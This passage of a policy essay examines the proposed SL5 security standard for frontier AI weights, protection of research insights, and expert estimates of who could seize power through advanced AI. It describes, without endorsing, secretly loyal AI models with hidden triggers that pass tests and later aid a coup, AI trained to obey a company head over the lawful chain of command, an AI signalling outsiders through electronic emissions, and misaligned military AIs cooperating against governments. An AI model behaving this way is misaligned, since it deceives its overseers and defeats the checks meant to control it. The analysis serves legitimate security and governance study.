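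The draft covers only the measures a company would have to start years ahead, such as buildings, chips and staff vetting. By comparison, a company could introduce the controls in RAND's SL3 standard within six to 12 months.

### The attacker and its target

The draft assumes an OC5 attacker, the strongest on RAND's scale. This attacker has the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion. The experts' skills are years ahead of anything public, and their state has spent decades gaining access to other countries' systems.

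Thiergart and colleagues mainly have in mind a company close to automating AI research, which they expect to get more value from its AI's discoveries than from selling access to the model. The design depends on this assumption because the protected network has no internet connection, so a company could not sell its best model online and still follow the standard for that model. It could keep its strongest system inside the network and sell a weaker one. Security at this level would therefore encourage the hoarding that AI companies mostly avoided in 2026.

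The developer would have to protect more than the weights. A spy could steal the research and software that would let a rival build a similar model, or plant an attack in the data fed to the model. The model's answers need protection too, because a rival can train its own model on them without having the weights, a method called distillation, as Townsend explains in *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026).

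### A network inside a network

The outer network can link several sites, including a research office in a city, but it has no outside connections. Data travelling between sites passes through two encryption devices from different manufacturers, so a flaw in one does not expose the data.

This network contains the "weight enclaves", which hold the weights and the chips that use them. The company trains the model, runs it and studies its internal workings there. Each enclave occupies a single site and runs only code that the company has tested and digitally signed. Researchers cannot experiment by trying out commands in an enclave, although this is a common way to do research.

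The AI's own experiments run outside the enclaves. A model in an enclave can write code for an experiment and send it to a restricted machine on the outer network. That machine has no direct access to the weights, so neither does any faulty or malicious code it runs.

### How slowly the data would have to leave

If an intruder reaches an enclave undetected, the final barrier is a hardware limit on outgoing data, as at SL4. An intruder who controlled the software could not raise that limit.

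The draft sets no figure for this limit. To illustrate the choice with invented numbers, suppose the weights take two terabytes and each token of the model's output takes four bytes.

| Limit on outgoing data | Time to copy out the weights | Output allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 MB per second | 23 days | 250,000 tokens per second |
| 190 KB per second | 4 months | 47,500 tokens per second |
| 10 KB per second | 6.3 years | 2,500 tokens per second |

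At 10 KB per second, the model would probably be obsolete long before the thief had all of it. But that limit is only 2,500 tokens per second, which is very little for a company that wants to run thousands of AI researchers. If each one wrote 50 tokens per second and sent out everything it wrote, the limit would allow only 50 of them. If they kept their reasoning inside the enclave and sent out one token in 100, the limit would allow 5,000.

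Thiergart and colleagues suggest ways to send less data out of the enclave. The company could remove the model's reasoning from its answers, combine results before sending them, or send only a plan for a less capable model to carry out. It could also move systems that need a lot of data into the enclave.

A developer with a four-month lead may need only four months of protection rather than six years. A limit of 190 KB per second would make the theft take that long, and would let the model send out 19 times as much as the slowest limit allows. But the developer has to plan for the smallest copy worth stealing. An intruder might halve the file's size, and so the time needed, by storing each weight less precisely. An intruder who reached several enclaves could also save time by copying a different part of the file from each.

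The limit does much less to protect the model's answers. At 2,500 tokens per second, the 16 billion tokens in the earlier estimate of distillation from Claude could leave an enclave in 74 days, and a spy on the outer network might be able to collect them.

### Buildings, chips and staff

Every part of the protected network has to be in a "red zone", built to the rules that American intelligence agencies use for rooms that hold secret material. The walls, floor and ceiling form an unbroken shell, normally without windows, that blocks sound and radio signals. People enter through a small space between two locked doors, which stops anyone from following them in. They cannot bring in wireless devices, cameras or microphones.

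The radio shielding is needed because working electronics give off faint signals that a well-equipped spy can use to reconstruct information. The racks that hold the chips in an enclave need their own shielding of 100 decibels, which lets through one ten-billionth of a signal's power. Thiergart and colleagues also worry that an advanced AI might deliberately vary these signals to communicate with someone outside.

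In an ordinary server, a host computer sends work to the AI chips and may be able to read their memory, so an attacker who controls the host could copy the weights. An SL5 chip would prevent the host from reading its memory. It would receive encrypted data, decrypt it internally and encrypt the results before the host could see them. It would also encrypt what it sent to other chips, refuse unsigned code and resist physical tampering.

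Existing chips do only part of this. Nvidia's Blackwell chips still rely on the host's processor to isolate memory and check code, and commercial chips are not designed to resist physical attacks. They also do not stop an attacker from combining permitted operations in an order that leaks the weights. A research design called Ascend-CC checks the order of operations. A company could instead merge operations into larger blocks that it has verified. It would not have to wait for new chips, but its software would be more complicated.

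The draft assigns every job one of five sensitivity levels. Staff at the lowest level get basic background checks and sign an ordinary confidentiality agreement. Custodians, who are directly responsible for the weights, are at the highest level. The company interviews them and their referees, closely monitors their work on protected systems, repeats the checks every 13 months, and restricts what they can do after they leave. Only custodians may enter a red zone without an escort, and two authorised people must be present at all times. Two people must also approve critical operations on the weights.

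An attacker can also get in through suppliers, by altering a chip during manufacture to add a hidden weakness that bypasses the other protections. The company therefore has to inspect important parts, for example with X-rays and electrical tests. It also tests a sample of its AI chips before accepting them, to check that they keep the host out.

### Problems the draft does not solve

**Training across several sites.** Each enclave occupies one site, so a training run spread over several sites would require moving large amounts of data between them on encrypted drives. At 1 MB per second, a two-terabyte update would take 23 days to leave an enclave, while a courier might deliver it within a day. Thiergart and colleagues suggest that sites might train separately and exchange updates once a day, but they call the idea speculative and say training across sites may not be feasible.

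One very large site might be enough. According to Help Net Security's *AI sovereignty makes data centers strategic targets for cyber operations* (2026), Anthropic and Amazon's site in Indiana has computing power equivalent to about 471,000 high-end processors. But adding SL5 protection to an existing site would be slow, because shielding a finished building takes time and the replacement chips do not yet exist.

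**Screening incoming data.** A developer has to keep bringing in training data, some of which may contain an attack. Under the draft, new data would wait in a separate area while software checked it and people reviewed anything suspicious. But Help Net Security describes research showing that an attacker needs nearly the same number of poisoned samples to corrupt a model, however large the training set is.

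This makes screening very hard. Suppose an attack needs 500 poisoned documents to get past a filter that catches 99% of them. The attacker would have to plant 50,000, which is only one in 20,000 if the training set has a billion documents. Thiergart and colleagues say existing defences are not good enough against sophisticated attackers and the problem needs a research breakthrough.

**Being ready in time.** The Task Force wants companies to have the option of SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to be able to switch to it within six months of deciding to. In May 2025, Thiergart hoped to give them that option within three years, ideally sooner. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* says that many people expect progress towards AGI within one to three years. OpenAI expects to have automated researchers by 2028, so SL5 could arrive after the system that needs it most.

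Switching to SL5 would also take longer than a four-month lead. A developer would have to start before it knew it had built AGI, and accept the costs even if the breakthrough never came.

### Why protecting the weights is not enough

A limit on outbound data that delays the theft of weights by six years would hardly delay the theft of an idea. A 100-page description of a training method might take up 300 KB, which could be sent out in 30 seconds at 10 KB per second.

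*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extends RAND's 2024 study of securing model weights to these methods. The researchers consulted 20 experts, ten at a workshop in San Francisco in May 2025 and ten in writing, and interviewed eight people in more depth. The experts judged which attackers could carry out each attack and which measures would stop them. The researchers turned these answers into scores, then adjusted the security levels where the defences looked too weak or too strong.

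Most of the experts worked in security, and only one had expertise in AI research. So the study is better evidence of how secrets could leak than of how much secrecy would slow research.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues identify 44 attack vectors, of which 38 come from the earlier study. Five of the six new ones involve ways for people to see or hear secrets, or pass them on:

- watching or listening from outside a building
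- hiding a recording device inside
- reading a screen over someone's shoulder
- getting an employee to reveal secrets in a friendly conversation
- learning secrets from a former employee

The sixth is poisoning a model's training data so that the model later collects secrets and leaks them.

Some of these methods are old and can work for years. In 1945, the Soviet Union gave the American embassy in Moscow a carved wooden seal with a hidden listening device, which the Americans did not discover until 1952. Other attacks need little skill. The experts thought even amateurs could exploit exposed passwords, badly configured systems and careless former employees.

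A valuable method can also be very easy to steal. The transformer, the network design behind today's leading language models, is simple enough that someone could give away its central idea on the phone or at a party. Larger secrets are harder to steal. The Cipher Brief's *The Front Line of the AI Race Runs Through Your Company's Chat Logs* reports that a jury convicted Linwei Ding, the former Google engineer charged in 2024 with stealing AI trade secrets. He had uploaded more than 1,000 confidential documents to a personal account. Monitoring software could detect an upload like that, but not an idea shared in person.

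A stolen method can improve every model the thief trains afterwards, though unlike stolen weights, it gives the thief nothing to run immediately. Efficiency roughly triples every year, so a rival a year behind on methods could save a great deal of computing power by stealing them. A thief would still need chips and skilled engineers, so a small criminal group could do little with most stolen methods except sell them.

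### Five levels of protection for ideas

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues define five insight security levels (ISL1 to ISL5), which match the five classes of attacker. A company also has to protect its weights to a suitable level, because stolen weights can reveal some of the methods behind them.

The higher levels rely on compartmentalisation, as the Manhattan Project did. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues explain it with the example of an invented company, where one team has found a way to train models with much less computing power. Dr Chen, a researcher on another team, needs to know how well the method works with different kinds of data.

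| Level | How Dr Chen gets her answer | What an attacker gains from compromising her or her team |
|---|---|---|
| ISL1 | She reads the full method in the company's records | Every team's methods |
| ISL2 | Her manager asks the other team, which sends a summary | Her team's work and whatever other teams have sent it |
| ISL3 | The other team sends a summary that leaves out the method, and software records the transfer | Much the same, but unusual requests trigger an alert |
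| ISL4 | Two people approve the transfer, and her copy carries a hidden mark | Much the same, but a leaked copy can be traced to her |
| ISL5 | An office passes on her request, and the answer arrives on a drive that two people have handled together | Only her own compartment, with no network connection to any other |

At ISL1, one successful attack can expose everything. At ISL5, a foreign service would need a separate operation against each compartment. But somebody has to combine the methods into a finished model, and a spy in that position, like Klaus Fuchs at Los Alamos, would see much more than Dr Chen.

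AI systems could make compartmentalisation either easier or harder. Automated researchers do not socialise or change jobs, so a company that relied on them might need to share its methods with far fewer people. But they would do better research if they could read everything the company knew, and anyone who controlled them would then have access to every compartment. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues see an early version of this problem in coding assistants. An assistant that can read all of a company's code may reveal one team's methods to another when it suggests how to finish a program.

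### What strict secrecy costs

ISL1 and ISL2 are mostly good security practices that many AI companies may already follow. Staff would notice the restrictions at ISL3, where they could no longer use their own devices or removable drives for research, and software would monitor for unusual behaviour.

Under ISL4, researchers would have to report certain relationships, follow strict rules on foreign travel and let the company review their publications. They would also have to take holidays, so that any wrongdoing they had been covering up might come to light while they were away. They could not use AI coding assistants that run on another company's servers, and security staff would screen researchers as they left the most secure areas.

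At ISL5, researchers could discuss their work only in approved buildings and might have to live on site. The company could give access to the most sensitive methods only to people with clearance from a single country, which would normally exclude the foreign researchers AI companies depend on. Excluding them could be the greatest drawback of ISL5.

The experts largely agreed that strong protection would require strong, expensive measures, but they disagreed about whether it was worth the cost. Most of those from intelligence agencies considered shielded rooms and soundproofing essential against a leading state, while some from ordinary cybersecurity doubted that these measures were necessary or good value.

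Nobody has measured how much ISL5 would slow an AI company down. If it halved the pace of research, a four-month lead would disappear in eight months. At the 10% slowdown that Aschenbrenner considered, the lead would last 40 months. A developer that needed only a few months of secrecy might accept the slower pace, but if it wanted to stay ahead for years, the security measures could reduce its lead more than spying would.

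A company can save money by protecting its weights more strictly than its methods. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of a company with SL4 protection for weights and ISL2 for methods. But a foreign service that could not get the weights would have good reason to steal the methods. A rival with large data centres could use the stolen methods to train a similar model, so the saving would be risky if such a rival was the main threat.

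### Whether a file in daily use can stay secret for years

Some people experienced in high-security computing think no one can keep a file in daily use safe from a determined state for years. The chips have to decrypt the weights to use them, people have to maintain the chips, and the attacker needs to succeed only once. These critics also expect companies to reject measures as disruptive as complete isolation, then adopt weaker ones and call them equivalent. In 2024, some of RAND's experts also doubted that anyone could stop such an attacker.

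RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) offers the best reply to this objection. It describes SL5 data centres for running trained models. RAND says companies could build these centres today with proven technology. Some connections would carry data in only one direction, and engineers would use mathematical proofs to check the most important components. The software would stay fixed, and few people could enter the building.

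This reply works best for a finished model. A company doing AI research changes its models and software constantly, and its researchers need to study the results. RAND accepts that the restrictions make these data centres unsuitable for many purposes, but recommends them for national security, emergency response and trials. It also says detailed design and prototypes should come next, so nobody has yet shown that a complete site could withstand a real attack.

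How long the developer must keep the weights secret also matters. If an attacker has a 5% chance of stealing them each month, the developer has an 81% chance of keeping them secret for four months, but only a 29% chance for two years. Protection that would fail over several years could still last through a short lead. But the attacker may have started much earlier. A spy who joined the company two years before it built AGI would already be inside when the lead began.

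The prediction about weaker substitutes is also hard to dismiss. Under the draft standard, the company's own head of security or site security manager certifies its buildings. Thiergart and colleagues ask whether self-certification gives any meaningful assurance compared with government inspection. A manager under pressure to keep research moving could approve a building that an outside inspector would reject.

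The objection is convincing for a large research company that wants to work at full speed, but it is too sweeping for a sealed site that runs one finished model, or for a secret that needs to last only a few months.

### Why the top levels may need government help

A private company cannot investigate its staff as thoroughly as a government can. Under the draft standard, applicants fill out a long form modelled on the American government's security clearance form, but the company can check their answers only against sources it can legally access. It cannot search intelligence files for an applicant's contacts with foreign agents. Privacy laws in states such as California and Illinois may also limit how closely it can monitor employees.

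Some equipment is also restricted. The NSA certifies encryption devices to a higher standard than the one in the draft, but only the government and its contractors can get them. A government programme for making chips in trusted factories has a similar restriction. Thiergart and colleagues suggest that companies might get help through classified contracts, arrangements for sharing information or new laws. An essay published by IFP, an American think tank, goes further and proposes a national sprint to reach SL5.

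Government help would not guarantee success. The Manhattan Project had the powers of a wartime state and still failed to catch Fuchs. The Cipher Brief notes that a 2015 breach at the Office of Personnel Management exposed the security clearance files of more than 20 million federal employees. Such files can help a foreign intelligence service find people who are in debt or otherwise open to pressure. A company that collected similar information about its custodians would create another attractive target.

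Accepting help would also give the government influence over the company. Officials who vetted the staff would learn about the project early and could decide who worked on it. They might refuse clearance to a leading researcher, or even to an executive who wanted access to the company's own model. The government could also threaten to withdraw any classified contract or restricted equipment the company relied on.

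The same secrecy would make misuse harder to notice. Staff in separate compartments would know little about what the leadership was doing with the system and could not discuss their concerns with outsiders. Independent evaluators might need government clearance to test the model.

The company would still own the weights, and a government would gain little control by only giving advice. But if it granted the staff's security clearances, approved the buildings and supplied the encryption, it might be able to stop the company from using its own model, even without a new law.

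## Who would hold the power: expert estimates

A government that vets a developer's staff and approves its buildings can influence who controls the finished system. If the system gave its holder power that others could not check, the holder might be a chief executive, a president, a foreign ruler, or several of these people acting together.

Any of these outcomes would be a break with the present, when no country earns more than a quarter of the world's income and no company earns even 1%, according to 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration*. Researchers who expect much greater concentration disagree about who would benefit. *New 80k problem profile extreme power concentration* describes a split between experts who worry mainly about the head of an AI company and those who worry mainly about a head of state. Researchers also disagree about whether anyone would have to seize power deliberately.

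### A 23% chance that fewer than 25 people take control

*Paths to extreme power concentration* (nonplus, 2026), written under a username for the research group Forethought, gives about a 23% chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling humanity's future. The estimate assumes that superintelligence arrives this century and that developers solve the alignment problem, so AI systems reliably do what the people controlling them intend.

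Those assumptions make a large difference. Someone who thinks there is a 70% chance of superintelligence this century, and a 60% chance that alignment is solved if it arrives, should give this outcome a probability of only about 10% (0.7 × 0.6 × 0.23 ≈ 0.10). The remaining cases are not all safe, because an unaligned AI might take control itself.

Most of the 23% involves a head of government. In one of the two largest routes, an autocracy overtakes the democracies in AI. The autocracy's main obstacle is the democracies' technical lead, which copying alone would not overcome. Once ahead, an autocrat would face little resistance at home, since he would already control the army and the courts.

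This route does not depend on the first developer keeping its lead. If an American company built AGI first and a foreign intelligence service stole the weights, the theft could help an autocracy overtake the company. Poor security could therefore shift power to a different small group instead of spreading it.

The other main route is an alliance between the head of a democratic government and a leading AI company. The company supplies the AI, while the head of government supplies legal authority and the armed forces. Each removes the other's biggest obstacle, because the company no longer has to fear the state and the head of government no longer depends on officials who might refuse orders. The legislature, the courts and competing companies could still resist, but they would have to recognise the alliance as a threat before it became too strong.

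Routes that involve only a company leader add up to about 8%. According to nonplus, this is low mainly because the company's own government could notice its growing power and intervene. On that reasoning, the estimate depends most on whether the government would notice and whether it could act. It already looks doubtful that the government would notice, because OpenAI was slow to disclose its mathematics model's escape and state laws reveal little about internal use.

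The numbers combine gut estimates with a simple model whose inputs are more detailed gut estimates, and nonplus gives them wide ranges. Multiplying guesses can make a small disagreement large. If a route had four steps and each had a 60% chance, the whole route would have a 13% chance. At 70% a step it would be 24%, and at 80% it would be 41%. Few people could confidently choose between 60%, 70% and 80% for a step that nobody has ever observed.

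The estimates' ranking of the routes is easier to defend than their total. A head of government already commands soldiers, police and spies and needs AI only to escape the limits on using them, whereas a company leader has to acquire both the power and the means to enforce it.

### How a company could outgrow its government

In *Could a company overpower nations?*, the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra (2026) questions whether the government could still stop the company. She starts with defence. AI systems can now find flaws in important software so quickly that developers need AI to find and fix them first. She expects defence against financial fraud, propaganda and drones to require AI too, until every country's armed forces depend wholly on AI to protect them from everyone else's AI.

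As long as several companies have equally good systems, a government can use one company's AI to check another's. Cotra thinks this could end once AI automates AI research. A lead of a few months would then become a much larger lead in capability, and other companies' systems might not be good enough to detect what the leader's AI was doing. She says we might have to "rely entirely on *Claude* to protect ourselves from Claude".

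The company could then gain power by selling its AI to the police and the armed forces after training it to obey the chief executive instead of the normal chain of command. Cotra compares the result to a government staffed by foreign double agents. Or the company could keep its best AI to itself and use it to develop weapons that threatened the American military.

People close to the industry seem to share her premise about the size of the lead. Daniel Kokotajlo asked an audience of about 100, roughly 40% of them from leading AI companies, how far ahead a company would be when it fully automated its research. Qubit's *Kánaán, világvége vagy totális diktatúra?* (2026) reports that the typical answer was about three months. With the fivefold speed-up from the earlier example, the gap would peak at 15 months of ordinary progress. The audience also expected the company to give up only a third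 of its lead for safety. A show of hands is less reliable than a proper survey because people can see how others vote, but the three-month answer fits the size of recent leads.

Selling disloyal AI to an army looks more feasible than secretly developing weapons. Building weapons takes factories and materials that a government could notice. It also takes time, and a company with a three-month lead would have little. Steckler (2026), in *A Skeptical Take on AI Takeover Scenarios*, argues that seizing "hard power" is much more difficult than many people in AI safety suggest. He is writing about AI systems that escape human control, but a company that tried to overthrow a state would face many of the same physical obstacles. The company would avoid those obstacles if the army bought its AI, installed it in the army's own weapons and trusted it.

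Cotra gives no overall probability, so her essay is consistent with an estimate of 8%. She calls the weapons scenario "plausible" and says it depends on how fast AI improves. She also covers a danger that the Forethought estimate excludes, in which the American and Chinese militaries' AI systems are misaligned and cooperate against both governments.

The main disagreement is about timing. Before a company pulls far ahead, a government can send police to its offices or cut the electricity to its data centres. Later, the government's own defences might run on the company's AI. Nonplus's reasoning holds only if officials act while the company still looks like an ordinary, if very successful, business.

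### Why rulers have needed other people

Both accounts rely on an old limit on power. A ruler needs soldiers to fight, officials to carry out decisions, and workers to produce the wealth that pays for both. Dean Ball, in *These Parchment Barriers*, an essay for OpenAI's new Strategic Futures team, calls this dependence a bargain between rulers and the people. He quotes the philosopher David Hume's remark that political leaders have nothing to support them but opinion.

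People who refuse to cooperate can bring down a government or stop a coup. In August 1991, Soviet hardliners sent tanks into Moscow to reverse the country's reforms. The coup collapsed within three days, after elite troops refused to storm the Russian parliament.

Ball thinks AI could remove each part of the bargain. Autonomous weapons could fight without willing soldiers, software could run most of the bureaucracy, and the state could raise its revenue from data centres instead of wages. A general strike would then do the ruler little harm.

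These changes would probably come at different speeds. AI can already do some office work, but building enough robots to replace an army would take years. A ruler might therefore still need soldiers long after AI had replaced the clerks. The machines would also need human mechanics, electricians and chip makers until AI could do those jobs too.

AI could even strengthen the old limit. An AI whose developer had trained it to refuse unlawful orders would not obey them out of fear of punishment, as a soldier might. The outcome depends on whom the AI obeys and who can change its instructions.

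The public could lose its influence without anyone planning it. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that economies and states have served people largely because they needed people to take part. As AI became cheaper and better, companies and governments that kept relying on humans would lose out to those that did not. States funded by taxes on AI profits would also have less reason to care what their citizens wanted. The Forethought estimate would not count such a case if no small group ended up in charge.

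### Three ways AI could help stage a coup

In the Forethought report *AI-Enabled Coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) identify three features of advanced AI that would make it easier for a small group to seize power.

The first is open loyalty to one leader. A president or general could replace staff with AI systems that take orders only from him, so he would no longer have to persuade thousands of people to support a coup. He could present the change as a way to save money or respond faster to threats.

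The second is secret loyalty. Someone with enough control over training could teach a model to behave normally in tests but serve them in certain circumstances. Davidson and colleagues describe military robots that pass their security checks and later carry out a coup. Tests can easily miss a secret loyalty. If a model changes its behaviour only when it sees a particular sequence of ten random words, an inspector has almost no chance of finding that sequence by trial and error. A model that helps train its successor could also pass the loyalty on.

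The third is exclusive access to abilities such as weapons design, hacking and political strategy. One project could gain this access by being far ahead of the others, or a few senior people could gain it by keeping the strongest system from their colleagues. A small group with the equivalent of thousands of expert advisers could plan a coup without help from human experts.

A head of government would benefit most from AI that is openly loyal to him, since he has the authority to decide which AI the army uses. A company leader lacks that authority, so he would have to rely on AI that is secretly loyal to him or on exclusive access to advanced AI. If the two worked together, the company could give the head of government better AI than any court or legislature had, and he could protect the company from investigation.

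A takeover could also happen without soldiers in the streets. In an interview summarised by Zershaaneh Qureshi, Rose Hadshar, who co-wrote the coup report, imagines a small elite using its AI to get around normal checks while elections continue. Courts and legislatures work at human speed, so a government with a vast AI workforce could carry out a hundred questionable actions while judges considered the first. By the time they ruled against it, the ruling might have no effect.

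### Whether to merge the Western projects

Some AI policy plans would merge the leading Western developers into one AGI project. Supporters hope this would end the commercial race, pool the available chips and make the project easier to secure. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) concludes that merging would probably do more harm than good because it would concentrate power, though the paper stresses how uncertain this conclusion is.

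| What merging could change | Likely effect | What could alter that effect |
|---|---|---|
| Racing between companies | Less pressure to neglect safety | Regulation might slow several companies too, and teams inside one project might still race |
| Customers' access to AI | Worse, because no competitor forces the project to sell | The project could license its models to many companies, which would compete for customers |
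| Exposure of wrongdoing | Harder, because fewer outside experts could recognise it or gain from reporting it | The project could have to publish its capabilities and risk assessments |
| Closeness to the government | Greater, because one president can supervise one project more closely than several | The law could bar the project from political lobbying or buying media companies |

The items in the right-hand column are weaker protection than competition. A company sells its products because it would otherwise lose money to its rivals, but a single project would sell them because a rule required it to. The project's leaders might become powerful enough to change that rule, and Forethought had seen no plan that would stop the project from ignoring its checks after that point.

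The best reply is that AI might escape human control. Forethought puts the chance of a catastrophe from misaligned AI below 10%, which is lower than many other estimates. Qubit reports that Kokotajlo's team puts the chance of human extinction from misaligned AI at 10% to 30%. Someone who accepted the higher range might prefer one project that could stop for safety checks, even at a greater risk of dictatorship. Cotra recognises the same trade-off, warning that keeping several companies equally advanced would leave each with less time for safety work.

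This reply depends on the project's willingness to stop. A government that had merged its developers to beat China might find a pause harder to defend politically, even with a larger lead. Merging could also prompt rivals to speed up.

Forethought doubts that merging is inevitable. If the revenue from AGI were more than twice the cost of building it, two projects could split the revenue and both make money. But this test overlooks that competition could reduce the total revenue. If building AGI cost $100 billion and one seller could earn $250 billion, two sellers would get $125 billion each at the same prices. If competition cut the total to $150 billion, each would get $75 billion and lose $25 billion. Antitrust law would still discourage a monopoly, and a government could work with several companies through contracts without merging them.

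### The case for many competing AIs

*Plural AI* (Ramez Naam, 2026) goes further than Forethought and argues for putting advanced AI in as many hands as possible. Naam, a technologist and novelist whose family left Egypt when it was a dictatorship, considers concentrated power the greatest risk from AI. He compares the technology to the printing press rather than to nuclear weapons. In 1501, Pope Alexander VI warned that printing could spread serious evils and that the Church needed full control of the presses. Naam thinks the pope was right to be afraid, but for the Church itself. Martin Luther later used printing to spread his criticism of the Church across Germany.

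He also doubts that the market will produce a single winner. Users can switch between AI models easily, whereas people stay with an operating system because their software runs on it and their colleagues use it. The frequent changes in first place since 2024 support this view. But Cotra's scenario begins inside the company, where a developer whose research had accelerated could pull ahead while its public products still faced strong competition.

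Naam thinks broad access would help defenders as well as attackers. A hospital or small business could use AI to secure its own systems without a large developer's permission. He expects attacks on software to get worse in the near term because attackers adopt new tools faster, but he thinks defence has the advantage in the long run. He also notes that many current attackers do not need open models because they trick commercial ones into helping them.

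Biological weapons are a harder case. A software company can send a patch to millions of computers within a day, while developing and distributing a vaccine takes months. The number of people with access also matters more when one successful attack could kill millions. If each user had a one in 10,000 chance of attempting and completing an attack in a given year, the chance of at least one attack that year would be about 10% with 1,000 users and almost 100% with 100,000. These invented figures illustrate why a model that would be acceptable in a few hundred laboratories might be unacceptable as a public download.

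Naam replies that every technology has caused harm and that the controls proposed for AI could lead to totalitarian rule. He would change his mind if he came to believe that an AI model by itself could pose a material risk of extinction. That is a demanding standard, since a model could help someone kill very many people without threatening the species.

Much of Naam's argument about power does not depend on open weights. He says that competition between several companies with closed models is already much safer than a monopoly, and that open models add further protection. A government could therefore keep several strong developers in business while stopping any of them from publishing a model that helped people make biological weapons. Customers would have less independence than Naam wants, but they could still leave a developer that abused its position.

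Having many companies would offer less protection against a head of government who could command all of them. If an emergency law put every developer under the president's orders, one person would control all the AI systems, even if there were ten competing ones. Having several companies protects against that only if some can refuse the orders and the courts support them.

### The case for public ownership

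In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, the journalist Ackerman (2026) instead concludes from the danger of private power that the government should take over the companies. He calls AI a weapon of mass destruction and argues that a few oligarchs should not control it. He points out that the public cannot see what happens inside the companies, even though some of their researchers think AI might kill everyone. One senior researcher at Anthropic puts the chance of this above 10% within a decade.

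Ackerman's criticism of Anthropic's draft AI bill is less convincing. The bill would let regulators block the release of a model that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause $1 billion of damage. He presents this as permission to cause any smaller harm, but a threshold for blocking a release does not by itself make smaller harms legal.

A better argument for public ownership is that nobody elected the heads of the AI companies, and shareholders cannot represent everyone AGI would affect. A government has to face voters, and its officials must obey a constitution. The United States accepted this reasoning in 1946 when it put nuclear weapons under a civilian commission. If AGI were as powerful as a nuclear arsenal, private ownership would be an exception to how democracies treat such weapons.

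The strongest objection is that nationalisation could create the alliance that nonplus considers one of the two most likely routes to extreme concentration of power. A government that owned the company would no longer be an outside check on it. Whoever controlled the executive branch would control the system that the courts and the legislature needed to supervise. A reader named Linch, replying to Cotra, thinks partial or full nationalisation is much more likely than a company overpowering the state, and worries about it for this reason.

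Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made a similar point in a CBS interview in September, saying that one government could abuse the technology "just as easily as a single company could". According to Obsolete's *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy*, he would consider some form of joint oversight by several democratic governments, which he said would take years to arrange. Obsolete objects that a truly democratic process would start by asking whether to build AGI at all, which Amodei and his competitors have already decided for everyone else.

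Amodei's objection does not depend on his motives, though he has an obvious interest in keeping his company private. The objection is strongest against a single nationalised project under a president's direct command. The government could instead own several projects and keep them separate, as it did with nuclear weapons after opening a second design laboratory at Livermore, California, in 1952. It could also give Congress a say in appointing the projects' heads. Both measures would make abuse harder, though the projects would still answer to the same government, as the two laboratories did.

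### How the American government can restrain a developer

American law gives the president several ways to pressure companies without taking ownership of them. The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets him require companies to fill government orders before other customers' orders. Federal agencies can restrict exports of sensitive technology, cancel contracts and sue monopolies.

Taking over a company is harder. In 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman seized the country's steel mills to prevent a strike, and the Supreme Court ruled that he could not seize them without authority from Congress. Congress could nationalise an AI developer by law, but the Constitution would require the government to pay the owners just compensation.

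Even a lawful takeover might not give the government a working AI project, because officials could seize the weights and data centres but could not force researchers to stay. In 2026, losing those researchers would have been a serious problem. Once AI did most of the research, losing staff would matter much less, so employees would have less power to resist an improper takeover.

The government has already used some of its influence, most clearly in June 2026, when it made Anthropic suspend two models and asked OpenAI to delay a third. In *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, Stead and Hobbs call another conflict, between Anthropic and the Department of War, a "warning shot" for future struggles over who controls AI. These cases support nonplus's view that a company cannot simply ignore its government.

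The two June interventions are weaker evidence that the government could stop a company from using AGI to gain power. Both limited what customers could use, but neither would have prevented Anthropic or OpenAI from running a model internally, which is how Cotra's scenario begins. Anthropic's draft bill has the same gap, at least in the part Ackerman describes. It lets regulators block a release, but that would not stop a developer from using a model it never planned to release.

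The June interventions also show how much power the executive branch already has. It could use the same pressure that can delay a dangerous model to punish a company for refusing an improper request, or to reward one that cooperated. A law that set out the grounds for blocking a model and let the company appeal to a court would keep most of the protection while making such abuse harder.

### Checks inside a project

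To prevent hoarding, Cotra proposes a rule that any model a company uses internally must also be for sale. Competitors, government agencies and outside researchers could then use the same system as the company's own staff. The rule would need to limit prices, because otherwise a company could comply by charging $1 million a question. It would also need to cover quantity, because a company that ran a million copies for itself and offered the public a thousand would still have an enormous advantage.

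This rule conflicts with caution about dangerous abilities. A strict version would have required Anthropic to sell Claude Mythos Preview, with all its hacking abilities, to anyone. Selling dangerous models only to vetted buyers would reduce the risk, but if the company chose the buyers, it would keep much of the power the rule was meant to remove.

Forethought suggests limiting the size of the lead instead. The leader would have to sell its competitors the weights of any model trained with a tenth or less of the effective computing power used for its best one. Effective computing power counts better methods as well as more chips. If better methods alone tripled it each year, a tenfold gap would equal about two years of progress. If automated research made methods improve five times as fast, the leader would have to sell the weights after about five months. Larger training runs would shorten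 both periods. This limit therefore tightens as research accelerates, while a fixed one-year delay would allow a growing gap in capability. Selling the weights would also give thieves more targets, because more companies would hold powerful models.

Other checks concern whom the AI obeys. Cotra wants developers to train models to obey the law rather than the company, with internal controls that stop anyone, including the chief executive, from secretly training them differently. A developer could require several people to approve each training run and keep records that no single person could alter. Auditors could then examine the training data and instructions as well as the finished model, which would give them a better chance of finding a secret loyalty than testing the model's behaviour alone. These controls would have to be in place before AI systems started training their successors,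 or the successors might inherit a loyalty that nobody had recorded.

A model that obeys the law offers more protection against a company leader than against a head of government. A president with a compliant legislature could change the law, and the AI would follow the new version. Developers could train models to refuse certain actions, such as helping to cancel an election, regardless of the law. But that would give the developers' judgement priority over the law, and people would disagree about which actions the models should refuse.

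Davidson and colleagues recommend that governments buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers. A secret loyalty built into one company's AI would then not extend to the whole army, and each system could watch the others for odd behaviour. Naam also wants developers to use one another's AIs as checks. Such checks work while the systems are about equally capable, but if one were far ahead, the weaker ones might not notice what it was doing.

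Hadshar suggests giving several branches of government access to the best AI, so that legislators and judges could keep up with the executive. They would need enough computing power to use it, and systems that did not report to the president or to any company under investigation.

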